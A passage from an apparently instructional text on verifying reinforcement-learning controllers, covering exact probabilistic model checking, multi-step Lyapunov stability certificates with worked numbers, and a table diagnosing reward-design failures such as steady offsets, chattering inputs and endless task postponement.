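The designer can instead test a deadline, such as a visit to each room at least every 100 steps, and apply the limits in the table to missed deadlines. Reporting the longest gap between visits shows how close the controller came to missing a deadline. Comparing the number of visits early and late in long runs can reveal a controller that postpones or abandons its task.

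With a finite model of the plant, the designer can calculate the satisfaction probability exactly. A program starts in the initial state, looks up the controller's action there, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. A run of a finite chain is certain to enter a group of states that it cannot leave, and it then visits every state in that group infinitely often. The probability of satisfying the patrol formula is therefore the probability of reaching a group that contains states in both rooms.

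Exact results can differ sharply from simulated ones. In the narrow hall, most short simulations show no safety violation, even though the safety probability is 0. In the two-state example, a controller that rarely moves to s₁ satisfies □◇b with probability 1, but most short simulations never visit s₁.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, applied exact checking to small neural policies whose weights a language model had written. COOL-MC built the Markov chain, and the model checker Storm computed the probability. In one case, the language model edited a policy to match a set of optimal actions. The edit raised agreement to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement about fuel, and feedback from the model checker then led to a repair.

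The experiments covered memoryless policies and requirements to reach a state, sometimes while maintaining a condition along the way. For a patrol controller with memory, the designer can check the product MDP instead. The result is only as accurate as the model, but *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), also covers models whose transition probabilities are known only within a range.

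### Stability certificates for trained policies

Stability is also a property of infinitely long runs, and a Lyapunov function can prove it without simulating them. The learner's estimate of the discounted cost may not be a Lyapunov function, because that cost can rise from one step to the next even when the controller is stable.

Suppose a robot coasts for one step at a cost of 0.1, brakes hard for two steps at a cost of 1 each, and then rests on its target at no cost. The remaining costs are:

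| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without discounting | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| With γ = 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |

The discounted cost rises at first because the expensive steps get closer and so count for more.

For trained policies, Long and colleagues add a correction, computed by a second neural network, to the learner's cost estimate. The resulting function V then has to meet their relaxed condition on the next M steps:

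(1/M) × [σ₁V(xₜ₊₁) + … + σ_M V(xₜ₊M)] < V(xₜ)

The weights σ are nonnegative and average at least 1, and a third network chooses them for each state. In the example, M = 2 with equal weights is enough even without a correction, because from step 0 the average of 1.9 and 1 is 1.45, which is below 1.81. The method trains the correction and the weights together on sampled runs, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.

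The condition was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it up. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for policies from three learning algorithms. In the second, a cart has to swing up a pole. With M = 20, the condition held at all one million sampled states for policies from two algorithms. A third algorithm was left out because its policy failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states.

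Sampling gives strong evidence that the condition holds but does not prove it. By the 3/n rule, the condition could still fail in up to 0.03% of the pendulum's states and 0.0003% of the cart's. Long and colleagues also exclude a small ball around the target, because trained policies often settle near the target instead of on it. If the condition holds everywhere outside the ball, the state must keep returning to the ball, but it may come to rest inside the ball without reaching the target.

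For smaller networks, they trained the controller and certificate together and used a program that checks every state in a region rather than only a sample of them. The table gives the share of the region that they certified as leading to the target.

| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.4% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Vehicle following a path | 61% | 65% | 66% |
| Drone in two dimensions | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

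Looking further ahead more than doubled the certified region for the pendulum but helped the other two systems much less. It also slowed verification, and the weights had to be fixed because learned weights were too hard to verify. The method has not yet scaled to systems as complex as humanoids, and there is no rule for choosing M. A run may temporarily leave the certified region on its way to the target, so a stability certificate does not show that the robot avoids a wall just outside that region.

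### Symptoms and likely causes

A failed test often points to a particular design choice.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The error settles at a steady offset | Squared error is almost flat near the target, or a penalty on the input makes the offset optimal | Make the reward steeper near the target, add an integral term, or penalise changes in the input instead of its size |
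| The input chatters, jumping back and forth | The reward is too steep near the target, or changes in the input cost too little | Penalise squared changes in the input |
| The robot stands still to avoid penalties | The failure penalty is too large for the learner, or safety has strict priority and every movement carries some risk | Use the smallest sufficient penalty, or state a tolerated risk for the whole run |
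| The robot postpones its task endlessly | Waiting always raises the discounted return slightly | Add a deadline, or a bonus that requires a minimum wait between visits |
| The return is high but the controller violates a requirement | Performance makes up for violations in a weighted sum, or a constraint limits only an average | Raise the penalty above its threshold, or limit the violation probability directly |
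| The error grows although the discounted cost is finite | The discount factor is too small | Raise γ |

Fixing one problem can cause another. For example, the comfort requirements of Berducci and colleagues made a car's controls smoother but its speed too low. The designer should therefore repeat the whole test after each change.

The same symptom can come from the reward or from the learner. To find out which, the designer can write a simple controller that does the task and calculate its return under the training reward, including all bonuses and penalties. In the earlier docking example with γ = 0.99, a robot that never docks earns 100. With a bonus of 50, docking after 20 steps earns only 59, so the reward favours staying away and more training will not help. With a bonus of 150, docking after 20 steps earns 141. If the robot still never docks, it has failed to find the better policy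 and needs better exploration or more guidance, not a larger bonus.
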